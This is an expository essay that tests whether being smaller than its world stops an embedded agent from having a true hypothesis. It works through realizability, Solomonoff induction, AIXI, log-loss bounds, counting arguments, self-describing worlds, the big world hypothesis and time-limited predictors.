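# Does being smaller than its world prevent an agent from having a true hypothesis about it?

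## The argument from size, and what realizability means

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. After each observation, the learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lower the probability of the others. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses with a prior probability above zero. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this is bad if the hypothesis is true.

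For this reason most theorems about Bayesian learning assume *realizability*, the condition that the truth is in the hypothesis class. Game theorists say that a prior meeting this condition has a grain of truth, and statisticians call a model that fails it misspecified. Research on *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they reason about and subject to its laws, includes an argument that realizability must fail for all of them. The argument is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so no true account of the world fits inside the agent.

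### The argument in five premises

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the argument with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and his mind has room for the entire game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, so she must be smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant infer that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A Bayesian starts with many possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but on their argument Emmy doesn't have room for even one correct candidate.

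A further argument appears both there and in the 2018 blog version, *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, and that part alone would take up all the room the agent has.

Neither text numbers its steps. Written out, with the unstated ones filled in, the argument is this:

1. The agent is part of the world.
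2. A part is smaller than the whole, so the agent is smaller than the world.
3. An exact model of the world is at least as big as the world.
4. A hypothesis can be in the agent's hypothesis class only if the agent can hold the whole of it, worked out in full.
5. Realizability requires that an exact model of the world be in the hypothesis class.

Premises 1 to 3 entail that no exact model of the world fits inside the agent. Adding premise 4, it follows that the hypothesis class contains no exact model, and adding premise 5, that realizability fails.

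Premise 1 is true of embedded agents by definition, but the others are less secure than they look. Premise 2 is ambiguous because "smaller" could refer to memory or to computing time, and an agent may be small in one respect and not the other. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a version about computation, called *irreflexivity*, which says that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own. Premise 3 ignores compression. A file of a billion zeros has an exact one-line description, and whether the world can be compressed in the same way depends on what the world is like. As for premise 4, Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*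 doubted that an exact model is always out of reach and reasonably asked which assumptions were supposed to exclude it, a question to which the five premises are one answer.

A commenter on Gelb's essay makes a more modest claim that doesn't rely on the argument from size. The commenter holds that nobody is likely to find a hypothesis class that people can write down in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. This is very plausible, but it is a claim about what engineers can build, and it would apply equally to a learner outside the universe. The argument from size is supposed to show that being inside the world rules out realizability, which is a stronger claim. Machine-learning researchers have taken up a related idea as the "big world hypothesis", and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a setting in which being embedded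 constrains an agent whatever its capacity.

*Naturalized induction* is the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. Demski and Garrabrant list it separately from realizability and attribute its difficulty to a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". That mismatch does not obviously depend on the learner being smaller than its world.

### Three meanings of "the truth"

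Premise 5 depends on what "the truth" means, and it could mean at least three things. The *exact history* is every detail of the world over time. The *true laws* are the rules by which the world changes. The *true observation distribution* is the probability of each thing the agent might observe, given its past observations and, if it acts, its actions.

The exact history of a world, its true laws and the true distribution of an agent's observations can differ enormously in size. Suppose a small device in a large city has a camera that points at one traffic light and records its colour once a second. The light runs on a fixed timer, thirty seconds red and thirty seconds green. The exact history of the city includes the path of every car and every molecule of exhaust. The true laws are those of physics, which may be compact, but the device cannot predict its camera readings from them without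 also having the state of the city and information about which events in the city are those readings. The true observation distribution is "thirty reds, then thirty greens, repeat". It fits in a few bytes of memory, and a device with that hypothesis predicts its readings perfectly without any other information about the city.

The example is an easy case. If passing cars trigger the light, the true observation distribution includes some of the traffic, and with enough such connections it might become as unwieldy as the city itself. So the distinction alone does not refute the argument from size. But anyone who uses the argument has to show that the observation distribution is too big in the case at hand, and the size of the world is not enough to show this.

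The standard theorems require only that the hypothesis class contain the true distribution over observations. In Hutter (2003), *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, the convergence theorem assumes that the class contains the "true distribution", a probability distribution over sequences of observed symbols. It makes no assumption about how the symbols are produced. The same is true when the learner acts. Leike defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next *percept*, meaning an observation together with a reward. Under this definition, two worlds made of different materials count as one environment if they return the same probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant write that the prior must give some probability to "the true underlying environment", which makes it easy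 to picture the world itself as the missing hypothesis.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Two idealized systems serve as reference points in this literature. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is prediction with a prior over all computable hypotheses. Take a universal Turing machine, that is, a computer able to run any program, and feed it a program made of fair coin flips. The probability that its output begins with a string x is

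M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program 20 bits long contributes 2^−20, about one in a million, and a program 30 bits long contributes roughly a thousandth of that. Short programs therefore dominate, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. To forecast the next symbol, the predictor compares M for each possible continuation. The hypotheses are programs that print observations, so realizability again depends on the observation distribution. M is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it exactly.

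*AIXI* is Marcus Hutter's extension of the idea from predicting to acting. At each step, AIXI weighs all programs that would have produced its past percepts in response to its past actions, calculates the average reward each possible plan would bring under those weights, and takes the first action of the best plan. It repeats the calculation after each new percept. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of all environments in its class. The framework is still used as a theoretical limit. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats "Universal AI" as the well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

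AIXI is a *dualistic agent*: it stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, like Alexei. AIXI is also harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside its hypothesis class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory defines rational behaviour only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. They do not object that AIXI is an idealization nobody could run.

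### What a prior guarantees without the truth

Some of the appeal of Bayesian prediction does not depend on realizability. We can see how much by scoring a forecaster by *log loss*. If the forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is log2(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their losses add up, and the total loss on a sequence x is log2(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

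A Bayesian learner's probability for x is the average of what its hypotheses say, weighted by the prior:

ξ(x) = w₁·h₁(x) + w₂·h₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For every hypothesis h with prior weight w,

ξ(x) ≥ w·h(x), and therefore log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/h(x)) + log2(1/w).

The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of h. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log2(1/w) bits, however long the sequence runs. If w = 2^−20, the difference is at most 20 bits. If h also predicts every observation correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, and the learner can give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most twenty times, since each time adds at least one bit to the learner's loss.

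The derivation doesn't assume that h is true, and it holds for every hypothesis in the class on every sequence of observations. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of the posterior as the learner's trust in each. An expert who does better than the learner gains trust, and the learner starts copying that expert before losing more than the fixed amount. On this view, AIXI need not "assume" that the world is computable, because its predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, whatever the world is like.

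The commenter who asked about the assumptions also worked through this bound, and then wondered how AIXI could be defined when the actual world has a prior probability of zero. It can be defined because the mixture ξ consists only of the hypotheses and their weights. Bayes' rule breaks down only if the mixture gave probability zero to something that then happened, and Solomonoff's prior gives every finite string of observations a positive probability.

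### What realizability adds

The bound compares the learner only with the best hypothesis in its class. If every hypothesis in the class forecasts badly, a learner that nearly matches the best of them forecasts badly too. Under realizability, the class contains the true hypothesis, so the bound also limits how much worse the learner forecasts than the true hypothesis would.

Suppose the observations come from a distribution μ in the class. No forecaster can expect a smaller log loss than one who uses μ, so the learner's expected excess loss over μ is never negative at any step. The total excess also cannot pass a fixed limit, so the excess at each step must shrink towards zero, and the learner's forecasts must approach those of μ. This reasoning fails for a false hypothesis, because the learner can do better than it at some steps and worse at others. These gains and losses can offset each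 other, keeping the total within the limit even if the forecasts never converge.

By Hutter's theorem, the expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, total at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. For w = 2^−20 that is about 13.9, so the expected number of steps at which the forecast for a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 is below 1,400. Leike applies a stronger result, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, to show that the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones for every event, including events about the unlimited future. Once the forecasts match the true probabilities, they are also calibrated, meaning that things forecast at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

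Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be poor. Such oscillation is also known outside this debate. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a case in which a learner's choices affect its data, and its beliefs keep cycling even with unlimited data, an effect the paper traces to earlier work by Nyarko.

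Results about action depend on realizability more heavily than results about prediction do. The known guarantees about action require it, but it is far from enough for them. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent whose class contains the true environment learns to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. It need not learn what other policies would have brought, because it never tries them. So AIXI may settle for a poor policy even with the truth in its class, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice of prior can make it misbehave drastically. Kim and Lee cite a theorem that no deterministic policy, AIXI included, can guarantee that, in every environment of the class, its long-run value ends up less than a quarter of the reward scale below the best attainable. They construct an agent that sometimes acts at random and comes arbitrarily close to the best value, but their proof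 also assumes a grain of truth.

Some guarantees survive when realizability fails. Hutter considers a true distribution that is missing from the class but close to one in it. If the total divergence between the two, measured by expected log loss, never exceeds a constant c, the earlier bound holds with c added to it. Leike gives an example where no distribution in the class is that close, a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. Solomonoff's prior excludes this coin but includes coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and its forecasts of the next few flips are inaccurate only in a vanishing fraction of cases.

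### A forecast that never settles

Gelb's example is at the other extreme. A learner watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Its forecasts then follow *Laplace's rule of succession*, which says that after n flips with k heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, this forecast converges to it. If heads and tails alternate, the learner misses the pattern and converges to 1/2, which is a tolerable summary. But suppose the sequence consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

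| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

The learner's forecast keeps swinging between about two thirds and about one third, however many flips it sees. At the end of each block, the learner favours the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it needs twice as many flips to correct itself as it did the time before.

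The relative guarantee still holds, but with a different limit. With infinitely many possible biases, no single one has positive weight, so the limit is no longer fixed and grows slowly with the number of flips. After n flips it is log2(n + 1) bits, which is 6 bits for 63 flips. By then Laplace's rule has lost about 61 bits, and the best fixed bias in hindsight, one third heads, has lost about 58. The learner is within 3 bits of its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis is nearly worthless, since anyone who knew the doubling rule would have lost nothing.

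The learner using Laplace's rule fails because its prior includes only coins of fixed bias, not because the learner is small. The true observation distribution is a rule that fits in one sentence, and a giant computer running Laplace's rule would fail in the same way. Solomonoff's prior does contain the true rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) bounds how far this prior's forecasts fall short of certainty. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, the shortfalls come to at most about 0.7 times the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the flips.

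## A memory of 40 bits in a world of 100 bits

The argument from size is simplest when "smaller" means having less storage. A world might consist of a row of 100 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with forty cells making up the agent and the other sixty its environment. The agent has no other storage, so its forty cells must hold everything it believes about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant have this kind of shortage in mind when they infer that Emmy cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her surroundings.

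### Counting the codes

Forty cells have 2^40 possible fillings, about 1.1 trillion. Sixty cells have 2^60, about a million times as many. Suppose that a fixed rule, the *decoder*, reads the agent's memory and returns a complete description of the sixty outside cells. The decoder returns one description per filling, so it can return at most 2^40 different descriptions. The share of outside states that have a code of their own is therefore at most

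2^40 / 2^60 = 2^−20, or about one in a million.

No possible contents of the agent's memory correctly describe any of the other outside states. The same reasoning shows that no program can shorten every file, since there are more long files than short ones.

An agent of m cells in a world of n cells can describe at most 2^m / 2^(n−m), or 2^(2m−n), of its possible environments. This share is below one only if m is less than half of n. An agent with 49 of the 100 cells could describe at most a quarter of the possible environments. With 50 cells it could describe all of them by copying the other 50, and with 60 it would have 20 cells to spare. So being smaller than its world does not by itself prevent an agent from having room to describe any environment it might be in. Real agents are nowhere near half the size of their worlds, however, so this exception has no practical use.

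By a stricter count, only 2^40 of the 2^100 possible states of the whole row contain an agent whose memory describes its surroundings correctly, one for each filling of the memory. That is one state in 2^60, which is the chance that a memory filled blindly would be right. A learner looks at its surroundings before it writes anything down, so the relevant figure is one in a million.

### "Not every world" and "not this world"

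The count proves that every decoder leaves some environments without a code, but it doesn't show which ones. If the sixty outside cells alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 to the end, a decoder with a "repeat" instruction can produce them from a few bits. So a 40-bit agent cannot have a true description ready for every 60-bit environment, but it may still have one for the environment it is actually in.

A decoder could have the answer built in and return the right sixty bits whenever the memory reads "1". We can prevent this by fixing the decoder before anyone chooses the environment, or by making the agent store the decoder in its own forty cells. The counting argument holds under both rules, and a striped environment still takes far fewer bits to describe than a patternless one.

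The argument shows that there are some possible worlds the agent cannot fully describe. To conclude that it cannot fully describe the actual world, we must also assume that the actual world is one of the patternless ones. If someone had set the sixty cells by tossing coins, that assumption would almost certainly be true. Whether it is true of the real universe is an open question in physics. If the universe had a short enough complete definition, a large enough agent inside it could in principle know that definition and its own location.

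An agent can also give a hypothesis some probability without being able to store it. A prior on which every outside cell is an independent fair coin takes one line to write down, and it gives each of the 2^60 outside states a probability of 2^−60. The exact truth is therefore in the hypothesis class (realizability), even though the agent could not write most of these states out. With a prior weight of 2^−60 on the truth, the learner's excess log loss is at most 60 bits, which is exactly what someone who knew nothing would lose on sixty coin flips.

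A useful prior has to concentrate its probability on only some of the world's 2^100 states. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 2^40 states can have a prior probability of 2^−40 or more, and 2^40 is also the number of states a 40-bit memory can be in. But this limit applies equally to a learner outside the world with unlimited memory. Unlike that learner, the 40-bit agent can run out of room for its data. Once it has read 41 unrelated cells, it must have lost some of what they contained.

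All of this concerns the exact history of the world. In a row of cells that never changes, the history is just the state, and in a deterministic world with known laws, a state determines the history. The count does not limit the agent's knowledge of the true laws. Whether the agent can know the true observation distribution depends on what it can see. If its only sensor reads one cell that alternates between 0 and 1, a few bits are enough, even if the other 59 cells are noise. If the sensor reads all 60 cells in turn, the agent's observations are the state of the environment, and the count applies in full.

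### A world that contains its own description

Commenters in online discussions of embedded agency have objected that a part can be smaller than the whole without having a shorter description. For example, a library of every 1,000-bit string, in numerical order, can be described in one line, but most of the individual strings in it have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits.

The objection can also be made about programs, since two programs can behave identically on every input yet differ greatly in length. Suppose a world's program contains a compact program for the agent's behaviour. A longer program with the same behaviour could contain the full text of the world's program, including the compact program. If the agent thinks of itself as the longer program, its model of the world is exact, and the world's program is shorter than the agent's. The agent need not know at the start that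 the two programs for its behaviour are equivalent. This shows that "smaller" has no fixed meaning for programs identified by their behaviour. I find it less convincing as an answer about storage, because if the compact program is what physically runs, the text of the world's program isn't written anywhere in the agent's memory.

Another construction does answer the question about storage. You describe a world with a hole in it, then put the description in the hole. Here is how that works in the row of 100 cells.

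Begin with the environment. Leave cells 31 to 70 empty for the agent, and fill the others with a stripe, so that odd-numbered cells hold 1 and even-numbered cells hold 0. Next, write a 40-bit record in a format that the decoder understands:

| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the hole | 0011111 | cell 31 |
| Length of the hole | 0101000 | 40 cells |
| Length of the repeating unit | 0010 | 2 cells |
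| Repeating unit | 10 | a 1, then a 0 |
| Spare | twenty 0s | nothing |

Copying the record into the hole, which it fills exactly, completes the world. To read the record, the decoder lays out 100 blank cells, repeats the unit everywhere outside the hole, and copies the record into the hole. The result matches the world in all 100 cells, including the 40 that make up the agent, so the agent holds an exact description of the whole world in 40 bits.

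The stripe can have exceptions, because the 20 spare bits could list cells that break the pattern, at seven bits per cell. Two exceptions take 14 bits and a third would bring the total to 21, so this format allows at most two. That makes 1,831 environments that fit: the perfect stripe, 60 with a single exception and 1,770 with a pair. They are a minute fraction of 2^60, as the count requires, but an agent that lives in one of them can still have a true hypothesis about it.

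The construction uses the same device as a *quine*, a program that produces its own full text without reading it from outside. At first sight, quines look impossible. A program that prints its own text needs an instruction to print the first line, then another to print that instruction, and so on forever. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy. English has an equivalent:

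Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole text, including the instruction.

A common complaint about quines is that their text contains the word "print" but not the machinery that carries it out, or the registers and voltages of the computer they run on. Similarly, the agent in the row of 100 cells does not contain the decoder, because forty cells are too few for a program of any interest. But in a striped row of a million cells, an agent with 400,000 of them needs only 20 bits each for the start and the length of the hole, and the rest of the record is as short as before. That leaves almost 400,000 bits, or about 50 kilobytes, for a decoder, which can reproduce its own text by the same device as a quine. The laws of the world still have to run the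 decoder, as they run everything else. A description of the world must also cover the registers and voltages, but they take up a lot of room only if they are irregular.

Another difficulty is that the record describes the row at one moment, and an agent that uses its memory for anything else changes the cells it has described. In a world that changes, the record could instead describe the starting state and the laws, which determine all later states, including the agent's own. The agent may not have enough computing time to work out those states, but that is a separate limit.

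### The map on the map

The earlier objection, that a model of the agent would fill the agent's memory, often comes with a regress argument. The agent's model of the world includes the agent, so it also includes the model itself, the model's model of itself, and so on without end. Whether this regress rules out an exact model depends on how the model represents itself.

A paper map of a town, 30 centimetres wide and drawn at a scale of one to a thousand, lies on a table in the town. If the map shows everything, it shows itself, 0.3 millimetres wide, and that small map contains another, 0.3 micrometres wide. The series never ends, but it contains no contradiction, and infinitely divisible paper would have room for every map in it. On real paper, the third map is already too fine for ink, so the limit comes from how fine a detail the material can hold. A memory of 40 bits reaches this limit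 at the first copy, because a separate copy of its forty cells needs forty cells, which leaves none for the environment.

The striped world avoids this because its record contains no second copy of itself. The record has no field for the contents of the hole, and the decoder uses the record again when it gets there. An online commenter compared this to a diagram of arrows that is mostly a tree but has one arrow leading back to the root. The diagram is finite, but you can follow its arrows forever.

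More generally, let r be the record and let F(r) be what the decoded record implies about the contents of the hole. The record is right about itself if

F(r) = r.

If the rule is "the hole contains this record", every r is a solution, but if the rule is "the hole contains this record with every 0 and 1 swapped", there is no solution, however large the memory is.

Other rules have solutions in some cases and not in others. Suppose that six of the twenty spare bits are a counter giving the number of 1s in the record, including those in the counter, and that the other fourteen have no meaning and are all 0. The fields in the table contain nine 1s, so the counter must equal nine plus the number of 1s in its own binary form. If the counter is 10, or 001010, it has two 1s, so the true total is 11. If it is 11, or 001011, the total is 12, and if it is 12, or 001100, the total is 11 again. No other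 number from 0 to 63 works either. But if we change one of the meaningless bits to a 1, the rest of the record contains ten 1s, and a counter reading 12 is correct.

Self-reference does not by itself rule out an exact self-model. A model can always describe itself exactly by referring to itself. If it instead states derived facts about itself, it can be exact only if the corresponding equation has a solution, and a little spare memory may be enough to provide one.

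### The big world hypothesis

A claim in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, sounds like the argument from size. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set it out in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, and Javed had presented it at a University of Alberta seminar in March 2023. According to the summary in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal *policy* (rule for choosing actions) or the optimal *value function* (estimate of future reward).

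Unlike the argument from size, this is a claim about many problems rather than a theorem about all embedded agents, and it concerns the best way to act rather than a true description of the world. A phone that plays Go is not part of the game and can easily store the rules, but it has no room for a table of the best move in every position. It therefore has the true laws and still faces a big world in Javed and Sutton's sense. In practice, an agent that cannot store the final solution should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current situation.

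Researchers had usually created this situation by imposing a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory or computation. Alex Lewandowski and colleagues argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that such caps are arbitrary and defeat the purpose of building larger agents. They try instead to derive the limit from the fact that the agent is embedded in its world.

Their world is an unbounded collection of cells, of which only finitely many are non-blank at any time. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood, and the world can run any computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life. The agent is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite set of internal states, which occupies a finite group of these cells. At each step it reads an input from neighbouring cells, produces an output and updates its internal state. If the outside world affects its interior only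 through these inputs, the automaton is equivalent to an agent acting in a world that it only partly observes.

Proposition 3 of the paper states that the automaton's capacity is at most the size of its internal state space, so it cannot realize some input-output sequences. The proof is that a machine with finitely many states eventually returns to an earlier state. An automaton with forty binary cells has 2^40 states. If it took one step per second and received no new input, it would start repeating itself within about 35,000 years, and it could never produce a pattern with a longer period.

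The proposition limits only what the agent can generate without input, since an automaton with a single state can reproduce a sequence of any complexity by copying each input to its output. This limit holds for any finite machine, whether or not it is part of the world. Embeddedness adds the guarantee that the agent is finite while the world is not, so the agent remains smaller than the world however much it grows.

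The proof mentions two limits that come from being inside the world. An automaton built out of the world's cells has a minimum size, so it cannot read and write at arbitrarily fine detail. The world may also need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton, so the automaton generally cannot follow events as fast as they happen. An observer outside the world might have neither limit. But coarse or infrequent readings may well make the true observation distribution simpler, since they hide detail that the agent would otherwise have to predict.

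Like the counting proof, Proposition 3 shows that some sequences are out of reach, but not that the agent's own world produces one of them. An agent surrounded by blank cells that stay blank observes the same thing forever, however large and computationally powerful the world is. Under the paper's definitions, every history in its deterministic worlds is the output of a finite program, consisting of the starting state and the local rule, even though the world is unbounded. If the starting state is regular enough outside the agent, this program can fit in a hole, as it does in the striped row.

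### An objective that rewards change

The paper's main results concern an objective that Lewandowski and colleagues call *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The interactivity of an agent over the next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

The difference between the two terms is large when the future would take a long program to describe from scratch but only a short one given the past. It is small for an agent that outputs only zeros, because both terms are small, and for an agent that outputs coin flips, because both terms are large and nearly equal. An agent that repeats a random block of 1,000 bits has an interactivity of roughly 1,000 bits once the block is in its past and the horizon is long enough to include the whole block again.

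Theorem 1 bounds the highest interactivity an agent can reach in terms of its capacity C:

αC − O(1) < maximum interactivity ≤ C + O(1).

Here α is a fraction below one, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The upper bound holds because describing the automaton also describes the behaviour it generates. The proof of the lower bound constructs an automaton that stores part of its past and uses the rest of its capacity to search for the next output that scores best. Any finite agent could therefore do better with more capacity.

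According to Theorem 2, an agent maximizing a practical version of this objective is limited by its finite capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In the proof for automata, "stops learning" means that the internal state freezes. This is a weak sense of the phrase, because the agent that repeats a stored block still counts as learning even though it acquires no new information. Its state keeps changing because it has to track its place in the block.

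For reinforcement-learning agents, the result follows from how the practical version is built. K is uncomputable, so the paper replaces it with prediction error. A predictor forecasts the agent's future behaviour. One copy of the predictor is frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn, and further learning gives the second copy no advantage.

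The experiment tests which networks can keep such a score high. There is no external environment, so the agent observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a policy network maps it to the next action. At each step the policy plans ten actions ahead, and an optimizer adjusts it to widen the gap between the frozen and the learning predictor, both linear. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, which lets the network compute complicated functions. A deep linear network lacks this step, so its layers together amount to a single linear map, apart from a rescaling of the output.

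The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a drifting wave that a fixed linear predictor could follow briefly, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it over time. The ReLU networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, while adding depth helped a lot but also made their behaviour oscillate more.

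This result about training methods is interesting but limited. The networks had at most four layers, but the optimizer worked through ten planned steps, so it was in effect training a network up to forty layers deep. According to the paper, the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

Realizability fails in this experiment because the true observation distribution lies outside a narrow hypothesis class by design. The optimizer trains the policy to act differently from what the current linear predictor has learned to expect, so no fixed linear predictor is right about the agent's behaviour for long. An external observer using the same linear predictor would also be wrong, but one who knew the policy network, the predictor and the training rule could calculate each action in advance.

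Under a different objective, an agent need not keep changing. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), the source of the two conditions in Theorem 2, proposes that an agent should minimize its average error over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on its capacity. In the striped world, an agent that read the outside cells one after another could learn the stripe, stop learning, and make no further errors. Continual learning is the best policy under this objective only if the environment is too complex for the agent to master, so the paper sets out criteria for the environment as well as an objective for the agent.

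## A predictor with a time limit that excludes the world running it

An agent can have enough memory to store an exact description of its world and still lack the time to work out what it implies. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) uses this lack of time to argue against realizability. He considers the obvious way to make Solomonoff induction computable, which is to limit the programs. The predictor runs every program shorter than l bits for at most t steps per turn and discards those whose output conflicts with the observations. A turn is one forecast and one observed bit.

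Take l = 20 and t = 1,000. There are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 strings shorter than 20 bits, so the predictor may run up to

1,048,575 × 1,000 ≈ 1.05 billion steps per turn.

The world must take at least as many steps as the predictor it runs, and the predictor takes more than 1,000. Every program in the hypothesis class stops after 1,000 steps, so none of them can be the world. Soares concludes that the predictor would assign "zero probability to its own existence". Raising the limit t doesn't help, because the predictor's running time rises with it. When t is a billion, the predictor takes about 10^15 steps.

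The length limit plays almost no part in this exclusion. The predictor's text consists of a fixed routine plus the numbers l and t, and doubling either number adds only one bit. If the routine takes 5,000 bits, the text is far too long to be a candidate when l = 20, but it is a candidate when l = 10,000. The predictor then excludes it only because the program runs too long. The 40-bit agent, by contrast, lacked the space for most descriptions.

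### When the observations are simple

Suppose the predictor's only sensor delivers 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The world still contains the whole predictor, which takes a billion steps per turn. But a program that prints alternating digits needs only a few steps per turn, and in a suitable programming language its text fits in 19 bits. Its prior weight is then at least 2^−19, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds 19 bits.

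The hypothesis class contains the true observation distribution, which is all the standard convergence theorems require. It does not contain the exact history of this world, because each turn includes about a billion events inside the predictor, and a program with 1,000 steps cannot list them. It also has no program that applies the true laws to the true starting state, because that program would have to work through the same events.

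The predictor's hypotheses rule out its own existence only if each program is treated as a candidate for the whole world. Every hypothesis then describes a world with at most 1,000 steps per turn, and no such world could run the predictor. But the program that prints alternating digits can also be treated as just a forecast of the sensor. It then implies nothing about what else exists, so a predictor that relies on it has not ruled out its own existence. A predictor that cannot simulate the world has no true hypothesis about the world's exact history or about laws that it must run forward, but it may still have one about its observations.

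### When the observations come from the predictor

Suppose the predictor displays the bit it considers more likely, and a camera pointed at a mirror reads the display. The observations now depend on the billion-step calculation, which makes them harder to predict. How much harder depends on the details.

If the world is a mirror that makes each displayed guess the next observation, the class does contain a true hypothesis. At each turn, the programs that still fit the data divide into those that print 0 and those that print 1, with a program that runs out of time counted as printing 0. The predictor displays the bit with more weight, and the mirror makes that bit the observation. Bayes' rule then eliminates the lighter group, and the heavier group is never empty. Because the class is finite, the eliminations must end, and at least one program matches the mirror forever. A program limited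 to 1,000 steps per turn therefore reproduces the results of a calculation a million times longer.

This guarantee disappears if the mirror lags by a turn. Suppose the only surviving program prints alternating digits. The predictor's guesses then alternate too, but the mirror repeats each one a turn late, when the program's output has already changed. The mismatch refutes the program at once and leaves Bayes' rule with no hypotheses to update. A prior that gives some weight to a fair coin would avoid this breakdown, but the coin would still not be a true hypothesis.

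The display could also show something less predictable than a guess, such as whether the number of programs that printed a 1 this turn is odd or even, which the predictor can tell because it has just run them all. There is no reason to expect a 1,000-step program to produce the same sequence. After 100 turns there are 2^100 possible sequences and fewer than 2^20 programs, so if the sequence has no special relation to any of them, the chance of a match is below 2^−80. In this case the true observation distribution is almost certainly missing, along with the exact history and any program that runs the laws.

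Even here, the problem comes from the form of the hypotheses. The predictor has the right answer in its memory before the mirror shows it, but its hypotheses are programs without input, so none of them can use that answer. If they could read the display, the program "repeat what is on the display" would be exact and very short. An outside observer with the same limits and no view of the display would be worse off than the predictor.

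Wyeth and Hutter prove something similar about agents without a time limit. They define an environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as input, so this environment is among the simplest in its hypothesis class. A variant called joint AIXI instead applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together, as one sequence that the world produces. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will repeat the last action.

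Such sequences must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, because the agent's own choices lie outside its hypothesis class. Rescaling the universal prior partly solves the problem. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, since some programs stop printing. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment in the class, including the one that copies its actions, whatever those actions are. It is not known whether anything similar holds for random environments.

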